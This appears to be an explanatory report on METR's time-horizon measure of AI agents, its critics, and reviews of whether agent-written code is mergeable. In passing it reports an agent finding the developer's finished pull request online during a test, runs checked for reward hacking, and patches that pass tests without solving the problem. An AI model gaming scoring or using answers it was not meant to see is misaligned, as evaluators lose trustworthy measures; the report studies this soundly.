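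The 66 shortest tasks take up to 30 seconds and involve a single step, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take a minute or more. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems, each designed to take an expert about eight hours.

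METR employees did the shortest tasks in a web app that could time them precisely. For longer tasks, METR hired people with relevant professional experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, whereas the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. If nobody succeeded at a task, they estimated its length. For RE-Bench tasks, people instead had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, and METR used their average result to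 decide what counted as success.

The models then tried the same tasks, using a scaffold that let them run Python code and shell commands. A program in each task's environment scored the result.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability $P$ that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time $t$:

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

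Here $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $P$ is one half, so $h$ is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Because a model tends to succeed or fail on similar tasks together, each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A family of four crossword puzzles therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

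### Reading the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50 percent horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to METR's later figure of about an hour. To find the horizon at another success rate $p$, we solve the equation for $t$:

$$t_p = h \, e^{-\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta}$$

For 80 percent success, $\ln(0.8/0.2)$ is about 1.39. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86. With that ratio, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon is about 10 minutes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a ratio of a quarter instead, which gives 12 to 15 minutes, depending on whether the 50 percent horizon is 50 minutes or an hour.

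With $h$ = 50 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.86, the curve makes these approximate predictions for five of the paper's example tasks:

| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 97% |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 81% |
| Write a script to convert data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 48% |
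| Make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing custom GPU code | 8 hours | 13% |

The trial's issues take two hours on average, and the curve predicts a 32 percent success rate for tasks of that length. This alone would reduce the naive estimate of time saved from about half to about a third, before considering whose completion times the curve uses to measure task length.

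Task time horizons are measured in the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model takes. METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. "Serial" excludes work that many people could do in parallel, so METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon also doesn't measure what the model costs to run. In the original study, more than 80 percent of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have cost.

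The 50 percent is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Developers who could tell these groups apart in advance would get much more out of the model than its average success rate suggests.

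The 80 percent figure is less reliable than the 50 percent one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon is in the middle of this range, so a small change in its success rate could change the estimate substantially.

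How people spent their time may help explain this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which has little to do with how hard the task is.

### Messier tasks and SWE-bench Verified

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. None of them involve coordinating with other people or agents, few can be ruined by a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. A program must also be able to score the answers, which leaves less room for judgement.

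Kwa and colleagues checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the task came from a real problem, whether it used up a limited resource and whether an early mistake could permanently lower the score. The average task had 3.2 factors and none had more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra messiness factor lowered success by about 8 percentage points. If this pattern held outside the benchmark, a model that succeeded half the time on tasks of average messiness would succeed about 11 percent of the time on equally long tasks with a messiness score of 8. This may overestimate the difference, because the researchers chose factors they expected to cause trouble for current models.

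Messiness didn't noticeably slow the models' progress. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves. But even the messier half contains no task as messy as writing a research paper.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using its reviewers' time estimates in place of measured human times. They did this for six models, including these four:

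| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The time estimates for the easiest issues probably caused much of this difference. METR counted every issue in the "under 15 minutes" group as 3.9 minutes, but the four that its baseliners tried had a geometric mean of 33 minutes, about eight times as long. Claude 3 Opus's horizons on the two sets of tasks differ by about the same factor.

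For o1, the two horizons are reasonably close, which is some evidence that METR's figures for early-2025 models don't depend on one odd set of tasks. But both sets consist of self-contained problems with automatic scoring, so both horizons could overestimate what a model can do in ordinary work.

For its third check, METR tested three models on its own unfinished work. It took five recent issues from an internal repository, split one in two, and had the repository's maintainers grade the models' solutions as they would a pull request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on one of the six tasks, averaged 0.45 out of 1 on another and scored zero on the rest. These results were consistent with the time horizons only if task length was measured by how long outside contractors took, which was several times longer than the maintainers took.

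The maintainers also needed an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each attempt. Three of the six tasks had taken them only five minutes to do themselves, so grading a single failed attempt could use up most of the time the model might have saved.

### What critics object to

Most published criticism of the time horizon concerns how few tasks it is based on and how reliable the human times are. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had just 14 tasks in that range. Only six took between two and four hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them.

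Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six tasks, though the fitted curve predicts that it should have solved about a quarter. If the tasks were independent, a model with that success rate would still fail all six about one time in six, so the result doesn't show that the curve is wrong. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also averaged only 4 percent on RE-Bench, where the curve predicts 13 percent. Both results suggest that the curve could overestimate success on long tasks, though they cover only 13 tasks in total.

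The same post offers another explanation for the six failures. Most of those tasks were from cybersecurity contests, and in early 2025 AI companies were wary of giving models dangerous hacking skills. The post also argues that a company could raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, because METR had published a description of each HCAST task. METR keeps most of the tasks themselves private, which makes it harder for models to memorize answers but doesn't stop companies from training models on similar problems.

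Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's researchers wrote that they had made about as few tasks as they could while getting acceptable error bars. The researcher explained that they needed a measure that was easy to interpret, and accepted that it used data inefficiently. In January 2026, METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

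The human times have several biases, and they don't all point the same way:

- The baseliners were unusually skilled. METR says that they averaged about five years of relevant experience and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This makes tasks look shorter, and so makes the models' horizons look shorter too.
- They were new to the code, which makes tasks look longer.
- METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.
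- Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. If only the fastest people finish a hard task, it looks easier than it is.

When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human baseliners, they measured a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying the baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low. By this measure, a model with a two-hour horizon would have beaten people who could probably have done much longer tasks with a better incentive to keep trying.

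In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much uncertainty in human completion times affects models' time horizons. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would move Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 50 minutes to between 64 and 74. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's between 22 and 115 minutes.

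The growth rate was much more stable. Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and this doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. However, how much of today's work a developer can hand over depends on the horizon's actual value, which is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, which could bias the trend as well.

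*Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, argues that METR's time horizon measure is too noisy to show more than that AI is improving at software engineering. METR has found similar growth in other domains, but the article says those benchmarks share many of the same problems. That is a fair objection to treating them as independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the growth is illusory, because the trend holds even with large errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans.

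Most models in the original study used a basic scaffold, and Kwa and colleagues accept that this may have understated what some of them could do. METR now chooses a scaffold for each new model by testing on a separate, smaller set of tasks. The options include two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR then runs the model six times on each of the main tasks, and people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

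### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Within about a year of the first study, the best models had nearly outgrown METR's tasks:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) | Cotra |

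The last two figures are from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems METR had, leaving little evidence to determine the upper limit. METR's David Rein warned readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

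With so few failures, small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but had less effect on earlier models. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May, when it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its chart.

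The obvious solution, adding longer tasks, is slow and expensive. The January expansion more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31. Someone has to spend days on each attempt, and baseliners fail most attempts at many of the longer tasks. Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess how long these tasks take people. Long, realistic projects are also harder to score automatically, so measuring longer horizons may mean giving up the automatic scoring that made the original tasks easy to grade.

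METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

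Training is one likely reason for the difference. Developers have improved models' coding and math through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. Time horizons are also mostly measured on tasks that a program can check. A model's horizon can therefore grow from minutes to many hours while its ability to do work that needs a person's judgement improves much less.

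## An agent working alone on the trial's own issues

SWE-bench Verified and the time horizon both use algorithmic scoring, so neither counts the work maintainers expect beyond passing the tests. In August 2025, a month after publishing the trial, METR tried to measure this extra work. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues that the trial's developers had already completed and ran the developers' own tests on the results. METR's staff then read most of the results to judge whether the projects could have merged them.

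The agent often wrote code that worked, but none of the changes METR read was mergeable. That helps explain why passing tests saves less time than it seems to. It doesn't explain why AI made the developers slower, because AI should still have saved time by METR's estimates of how long the changes would take to fix.

### How METR ran and graded the agent

Fifteen of the issues came from stdlib, the JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python library that tests programs by generating many inputs. The developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. This is lower than the two-hour average for the whole trial because METR kept only issues where the developer had written tests, and started with the shortest. Still, METR (2026) reported that the developers' versions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in a sample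 from SWE-bench Verified.

For each issue, METR restored the repository to its state just before the developer's fix and installed the software it depended on. The agent had a basic scaffold with tools for viewing, searching and editing files and for running Python and shell commands. METR instructed it to solve the issue, test the solution, run any linters the project had (programs that check code for style and likely mistakes) and open a pull request. The agent couldn't see the developer's tests.

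The agent did have internet access, and in several runs it found the developer's finished pull request on GitHub. METR threw those runs out.

The agent passed all of the developer's tests in 38 percent of the remaining runs, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 57 percent. For the holistic scoring, METR randomly picked one run for each of the 18 issues but had time to review only 15. Four of those 15 had passed the tests.

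The 38 percent is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon predicts. That horizon is 50 minutes, and the fitted curve gives about 41 percent for a 78-minute task. METR considers this substantial evidence that getting the code to work on these issues was no harder than on benchmark tasks that take people about an hour.

If anything, the agent did better than the benchmark implies, because the 78 minutes are maintainers' time and the time horizon is mostly based on outsiders' time. If outsiders had needed 5 to 18 times longer on these issues, as they did on METR's own, 78 minutes would become 6.5 to 23 hours, and the curve would predict a success rate of 5 to 15 percent. The slowdown may have been smaller here, since the issues are clearly written and come from well-documented projects. Either way, these issues offer little support for the claim that the model could write working code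 for benchmarks but not for the trial's projects.

### What the changes lacked

METR checked each change for five kinds of problem and counted it as mergeable only if it had none of them:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standards | 89% | 75% |
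| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The documentation row leaves out two issues that didn't need documentation. "Other problems" includes code that is wordy, fragile or hard to read. One of the four passing changes also had a fault in its core functionality that the developer's tests missed.

Every change had at least three of the five problems, nine had at least four, and three had all five. Apart from core functionality, the changes that passed the tests averaged three problems each, the same as the ones that failed. Only four changes passed, so this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a test score carries little information about the rest of the work.

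Some of these problems may come from the instructions. METR's prompt didn't mention documentation. It told the agent to include any scripts it had used for testing, but didn't ask for tests written to the project's standards. METR points out that each problem might be easy to fix on its own, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. But the prompt did tell the agent to run the project's linters, and 11 of the 15 changes still had linting, formatting or typing problems.

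METR considers it possible but unlikely that software written by AI won't need the documentation and formatting standards that suit human programmers, because such standards generally become more useful as projects grow. Even if AI software didn't need them, the comparison with the trial would be unaffected, because the developers there had to meet the existing standards to get their changes merged.

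### One function from start to finish

One of the stdlib issues was a request for a function that extracts part of a string, such as the first three letters of "hello". JavaScript's built-in function for this counts units of storage, which don't always match the characters a reader sees. An emoji of a family of four looks like one character but takes up eleven units, so the built-in function can split it. The new function, `sliceGraphemeClusters`, had to take a string, a start position and an end position, and count in the characters a reader sees, which programmers call grapheme clusters.

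The developer wrote 26 test cases covering ten kinds of input. In one, the string is made up of emoji of a tulip, a family of four and a pointing hand. Positions count from zero, so asking for the piece from 1 to 2 should return the whole family and nothing else. Other tests use Hindi and Chinese text, negative positions that count back from the end of the string, and end positions that are too large.

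The developer's code uses stdlib's existing function for counting grapheme clusters, then steps through the string and copies the clusters between the start and end positions. The agent's code lists every boundary between clusters, looks up the two it needs and cuts the string there. It passed the developer's tests, and METR judged the two versions functionally identical.

METR still found all four other problems: inadequate tests, inadequate documentation, linting or formatting problems, and poor code quality. The agent had written its own code to find the clusters without using the existing counting function, and had added unnecessary input checks. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the change mergeable, the shortest time for any change that passed the tests.

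The function is only a small part of what stdlib expects. According to stdlib's *Overview for New Contributors*, every package needs speed benchmarks, help text, a documentation page, type definitions with their own tests, example code and tests that ideally run every line. These requirements probably account for many of the 500 lines in a typical change. The guide also says that contributors often save time by copying the files from a similar package, so 15 minutes for the missing parts may be realistic for someone who knows which package to copy.

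METR estimated that the 15 changes would take an average of 42 minutes each to make mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11.

The two groups overlapped, though. On another stdlib issue, the agent wrote a function that runs a piece of code on every item in an array. METR found no problem with the function's core functionality but estimated that the work needed 30 minutes of fixes, because it lacked adequate tests and documentation and had linting or formatting problems.

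By contrast, one of the Hypothesis changes failed two kinds of test but needed only 20 minutes of further work. A user had asked for Hypothesis to accept type aliases, which are alternative names for data types. The agent's change found the type behind the alias and generated values for that type, as the user had suggested. But Hypothesis also lets people register their own way of generating values for a type, and the change ignored anything they had registered for the alias. The developer's version handled this with only a few extra lines.

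### How much the review can establish

Only the four passing changes directly test whether algorithmic scoring overestimates how much of an agent's work is mergeable, because the other 11 had already failed. If none of $k$ changes is mergeable, the highest true rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this standard formula to calculate how many flawless drafts someone would have to check before trusting a model to work unchecked. For $k$ = 4, the formula gives 53 percent. So half of the agent's passing changes could have been mergeable, since METR would still have had about a 6 percent chance of drawing four that weren't. METR's first chart of the result showed an interval from zero to zero, which METR corrected the next day.

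The failing changes provide some indirect evidence, since all 15 had at least two problems besides core functionality. If passing changes are no better in these respects, as the table suggests, then $k$ is effectively 15 and the upper limit falls to 18 percent. That limit is probably too strict, because most of the issues came from a single project with unusually detailed requirements, and a less demanding project might have accepted some of the same work.

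Another weakness is that METR's own staff reviewed the changes. They knew an AI had written them, and they didn't grade the developers' versions the same way for comparison. Real maintainers might have been stricter or more lenient. METR (2026) addressed these problems in a larger review by maintainers who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

Selecting issues that came with tests probably made the agent look better on algorithmic scoring, because issues that are easy to test also tend to be clearly specified. The two projects' high standards made it look worse on holistic scoring. METR expects agents to do better on documentation, formatting and test coverage in the many software projects with lower standards.

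The scaffold also limited the agent, which made a single attempt without feedback. METR didn't use more elaborate methods, such as running many attempts in parallel, and describes the setup as realistic but not an upper bound on what the model could do. The result therefore shows how often the model finished an issue alone in one attempt. A developer in the trial could have got more out of the model by looking at its work and asking for the missing documentation, which it might have supplied a minute later.

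METR's estimates of fix times are weaker evidence than the test results, and METR calls them very rough and subjective. The reviewers hadn't written the original changes, and they could see the developer's finished version when they made their estimates. A developer working on a new issue has no finished version to compare against and has to discover what is wrong, so real fixes could easily take longer.

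### Can an agent save time if all of its work needs fixing?

It can, if fixing the work is faster than starting from scratch. As an illustration, suppose that a developer hands an issue to the agent, waits, reviews the result and fixes it:

$$T_{\text{AI}} = t_{\text{prompt}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{fix}}$$

Lijo uses a similar formula but counts repair time only for drafts in which the person finds a mistake. Here every change needs repair, so the repair time always counts.

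Without AI, the average issue takes 78 minutes. If the fix takes 42 minutes, AI saves time as long as prompting, waiting and reviewing take less than 36 minutes in total. With a 19 percent slowdown, the whole process would take 78 × 1.19, or about 93 minutes, so prompting, waiting and reviewing would have to take about 51 minutes.

| Changes | Time to fix | Prompting, waiting and reviewing at break-even | The same steps for a 19% slowdown |
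|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 26 min | 52 min | 67 min |
| Failed the tests | 48 min | 30 min | 45 min |
| All 15 | 42 min | 36 min | 51 min |

The first two rows use an assumed time of 78 minutes by hand for both groups of issues, but the issues where the agent passed the tests may well have been easier.

Fifty-one minutes is a long time to spend prompting, reviewing and waiting. In the trial's screen recordings, Becker and colleagues found that developers spent about 13 percent of their time reviewing AI output and waiting for it when AI was allowed, which would be 12 minutes of a 93-minute issue. Prompting would have to take the other 39 minutes. METR's fix times could instead be too low, but prompting and fixing would still have to take 81 minutes in total, which is longer than doing the whole issue by hand.

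The 78-minute average could also be slightly too high for work without AI, because METR took the times from the trial, where developers could use AI on 31 of the 56 issues from these two projects. If about half of the 18 issues allowed AI, and AI made those take 19 percent longer, the average without it would be about 71 minutes. The break-even point would then fall from 36 minutes to 29, still well above 12.

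This arithmetic shows that an agent can be worth using even if it produces no mergeable changes. It doesn't describe how the developers worked, since they could use the model for parts of an issue or not at all.

The clean-up work accounts for part of the gap between the benchmarks and the trial. Changes that passed the tests needed about a third of the original time to finish. In the earlier example of 100 one-hour issues, adding 20 minutes for each of the 50 passing changes raises the total from about 50 hours to about 67. That increase is roughly a quarter of the difference between 50 and 119 hours, and the developer would still finish much sooner than by hand.

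**The result changes if the developer throws the agent's work away.** Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, accounted for this when calculating time savings on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. In their main scenario, an expert asks a model to do a task, reviews the work and tries again if it isn't good enough. If no attempt is satisfactory, the expert does the whole task by hand. Lijo notes that OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, while the paper's figure for GPT-5, including review and rework, was a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times.

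Under that rule, a developer who accepted only mergeable work would have rejected all 15 changes METR reviewed. Each issue would have taken the full 78 minutes plus the time spent on the agent, so AI would have slowed the developer every time. Even if the developer rejected only half of the changes and spent 42 minutes fixing each of the others, the break-even point would fall from 36 minutes to 18.

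Unmergeable output is therefore not enough by itself to cause a slowdown. The time lost depends on how much of the output a developer can keep and how long it takes to find out. A developer who spends 15 minutes prompting, waiting and reviewing, then gives up and does a 78-minute issue from scratch, ends up 19 percent slower.

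## Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass SWE-bench

How much time a developer loses by using an agent depends on how much of the agent's work is acceptable. METR's August 2025 review included only four changes that passed the tests, too few to estimate the acceptable share. In a larger METR review, published in March 2026, project maintainers judged 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified and accepted about 40 percent of those that had passed the benchmark's tests. Correcting for the maintainers' own inconsistency brings the figure closer to 60 percent.

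### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models scored about as well on those 95 as on the whole benchmark.

The patches came from earlier Epoch AI runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated grader. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. A maintainer then accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and rated how close it was to being mergeable.

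METR mixed in 47 golden patches, which people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which ones, or that those had been merged. Blinding matters here because some maintainers object to AI authorship itself. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for flagging a pull request as low-quality AI output ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". The blinding wasn't perfect, since AI-written code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a golden patch.

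The maintainers also saw some issues several times, with a different patch each time. METR spread these patches over separate rounds and found no sign that seeing an issue again made the maintainers harsher or more lenient.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the golden patches, although their projects had merged all of them. Most of the objections seem to have been small. On average, the maintainers rated the golden patches 90 percent of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85 percent of the patches at least 80 percent of the way there.

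If maintainers turn down a third of the work that their own projects accepted, some of their rejections of AI patches must be equally debatable. METR corrects for this by dividing. Suppose that a share $m$ of patches is truly mergeable, and that a maintainer accepts a mergeable patch with probability $g$ and never accepts an unmergeable one. The share they accept is then $a = gm$, so

$$m = \frac{a}{g}$$

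When $g$ is 68 percent and maintainers approve 34 percent of a model's patches, the model's adjusted rate is 50 percent. The adjustment doesn't change the automated grader's scores, because every golden patch passes the grader.

METR reports a gap between the test scores and the merge rates of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Together with the 68 percent, those two gaps imply the approximate averages in this table:

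| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 34% | 24.2 points |

These percentages are out of all the issues the models attempted, and METR counts a patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would have rejected.

The raw gap is better for predicting how often one of these maintainers would approve a model's first draft. The adjusted gap estimates how far the models fell short of work the projects had accepted. It is more useful for explaining the trial, where developers had to get their changes through review whether or not they used AI.

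The adjusted figures imply that about 58 percent of the patches that passed the tests were mergeable. METR describes the remaining 42 percent as roughly half. The adjustment may slightly overstate the mergeable share, because it assumes that maintainers never accept unmergeable patches. If they accepted one in ten unmergeable patches, the mergeable share would be about 51 percent.

### What was wrong with the rejected patches

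Maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection. METR ranks the reasons by how serious they are:

- **Code quality.** The patch is wordy, say, or ignores the project's conventions. The stdlib change that didn't use the library's existing counting function had this kind of fault.
- **Breaking other code.** The patch fixes the issue but damages something else, as the pandas correlation fix did to covariances.
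- **Core functionality.** The patch doesn't correctly resolve the issue, even though it passes the tests.

Some rejections had no recorded reason. The mix of reasons changed from model to model, and METR also calculated a time horizon for each model on the benchmark's issues, once from the test results and once from the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Reviewed patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
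|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of issues with an acceptable patch rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus barely increased the number of acceptable patches over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it turned many outright failures into working code that maintainers rejected only for its quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

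The trial's developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the faults they had to look for probably included many of the more serious kind. A fix that works for the example in the issue but fails for other inputs takes longer to catch than a wordy function, which is easy to see in the code. A developer who misses such a fault may have to deal with it after review.

The horizon estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's issues take people less than an hour, and METR had to extrapolate beyond the data to find where some of the curves cross 50 percent. METR is confident only that horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on the maintainers' verdicts.

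### How far the gap could move

Nobody had asked the models to write tests, so METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included proper ones, which made the review more lenient. All four passing changes in the August 2025 review had inadequate tests, so enforcing that requirement could have led the maintainers to reject many more patches.

In another respect, METR's procedure was hard on the models, because each got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a golden patch is the final version, often after a reviewer has asked for changes. The procedure would have counted the first version of the pandas correlation fix as a rejection, because the maintainer requested changes. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

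The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, because those checks no longer work on old versions of a project, though METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Missing checks could make a reviewer more cautious or let mistakes through, but the golden patches were also reviewed without them, so the adjustment should remove part of the effect. The age of the issues is harder to correct for. A maintainer might have accepted a golden patch because they recognized it, which would make the models look worse by comparison. If a project's standards had risen since the original merge, maintainers might have rejected more golden patches, which would make the models look better by comparison.

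The 68 percent acceptance rate for golden patches is one of two numbers in the calculation that rest on very little data. It comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty.

The gap also depends on the assumption that a patch that fails the tests is never mergeable. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for a rate of 1 in 27 narrows the gap by only about two points. But METR didn't choose the patches at random, and the sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as 19 percent, which would halve the adjusted gap to about 12 points. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in dozens of tasks, which is a reason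 to suspect that the true rate is above 1 in 27.

Either error alone would leave a clear gap. The gap would nearly disappear only if both errors were close to their limits in the models' favour, which is unlikely. It also appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the data can't show whether the project or the reviewer was demanding.

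### Did merge rates improve?

METR also compared how fast the two measures rose as newer models came out. The adjusted merge rate gained 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10 percent level but not at 5 percent. METR treats it as weak evidence, because it depends heavily on what goes into the calculation:

| Data | Gap | Merge rate's shortfall in points gained per year (standard error) |
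|---|---|---|
| All five models, raw | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The row without GPT-5 covers only models that were the best available when they came out. Leaving out GPT-5 cuts the shortfall by more than half. The sign flips for scikit-learn, where merge rates rose faster than test scores.

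The 9.6-point shortfall, even if real, doesn't mean that passing patches were getting worse. The figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year. If 58 percent of passing patches had been mergeable throughout, the merge rate would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 fewer than test scores. METR measured a slightly smaller shortfall.

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions whether merge rates rose at all. It compares three descriptions of METR's five merge rates: a steady rise, a single jump around the end of 2024, and no change. It tests them with leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets one model aside, fits each description to the other four, and measures the error in predicting the missing rate. No change had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the jump and 0.0129 for the steady rise. The blogger concluded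 that language models hadn't become better at programming for over a year.

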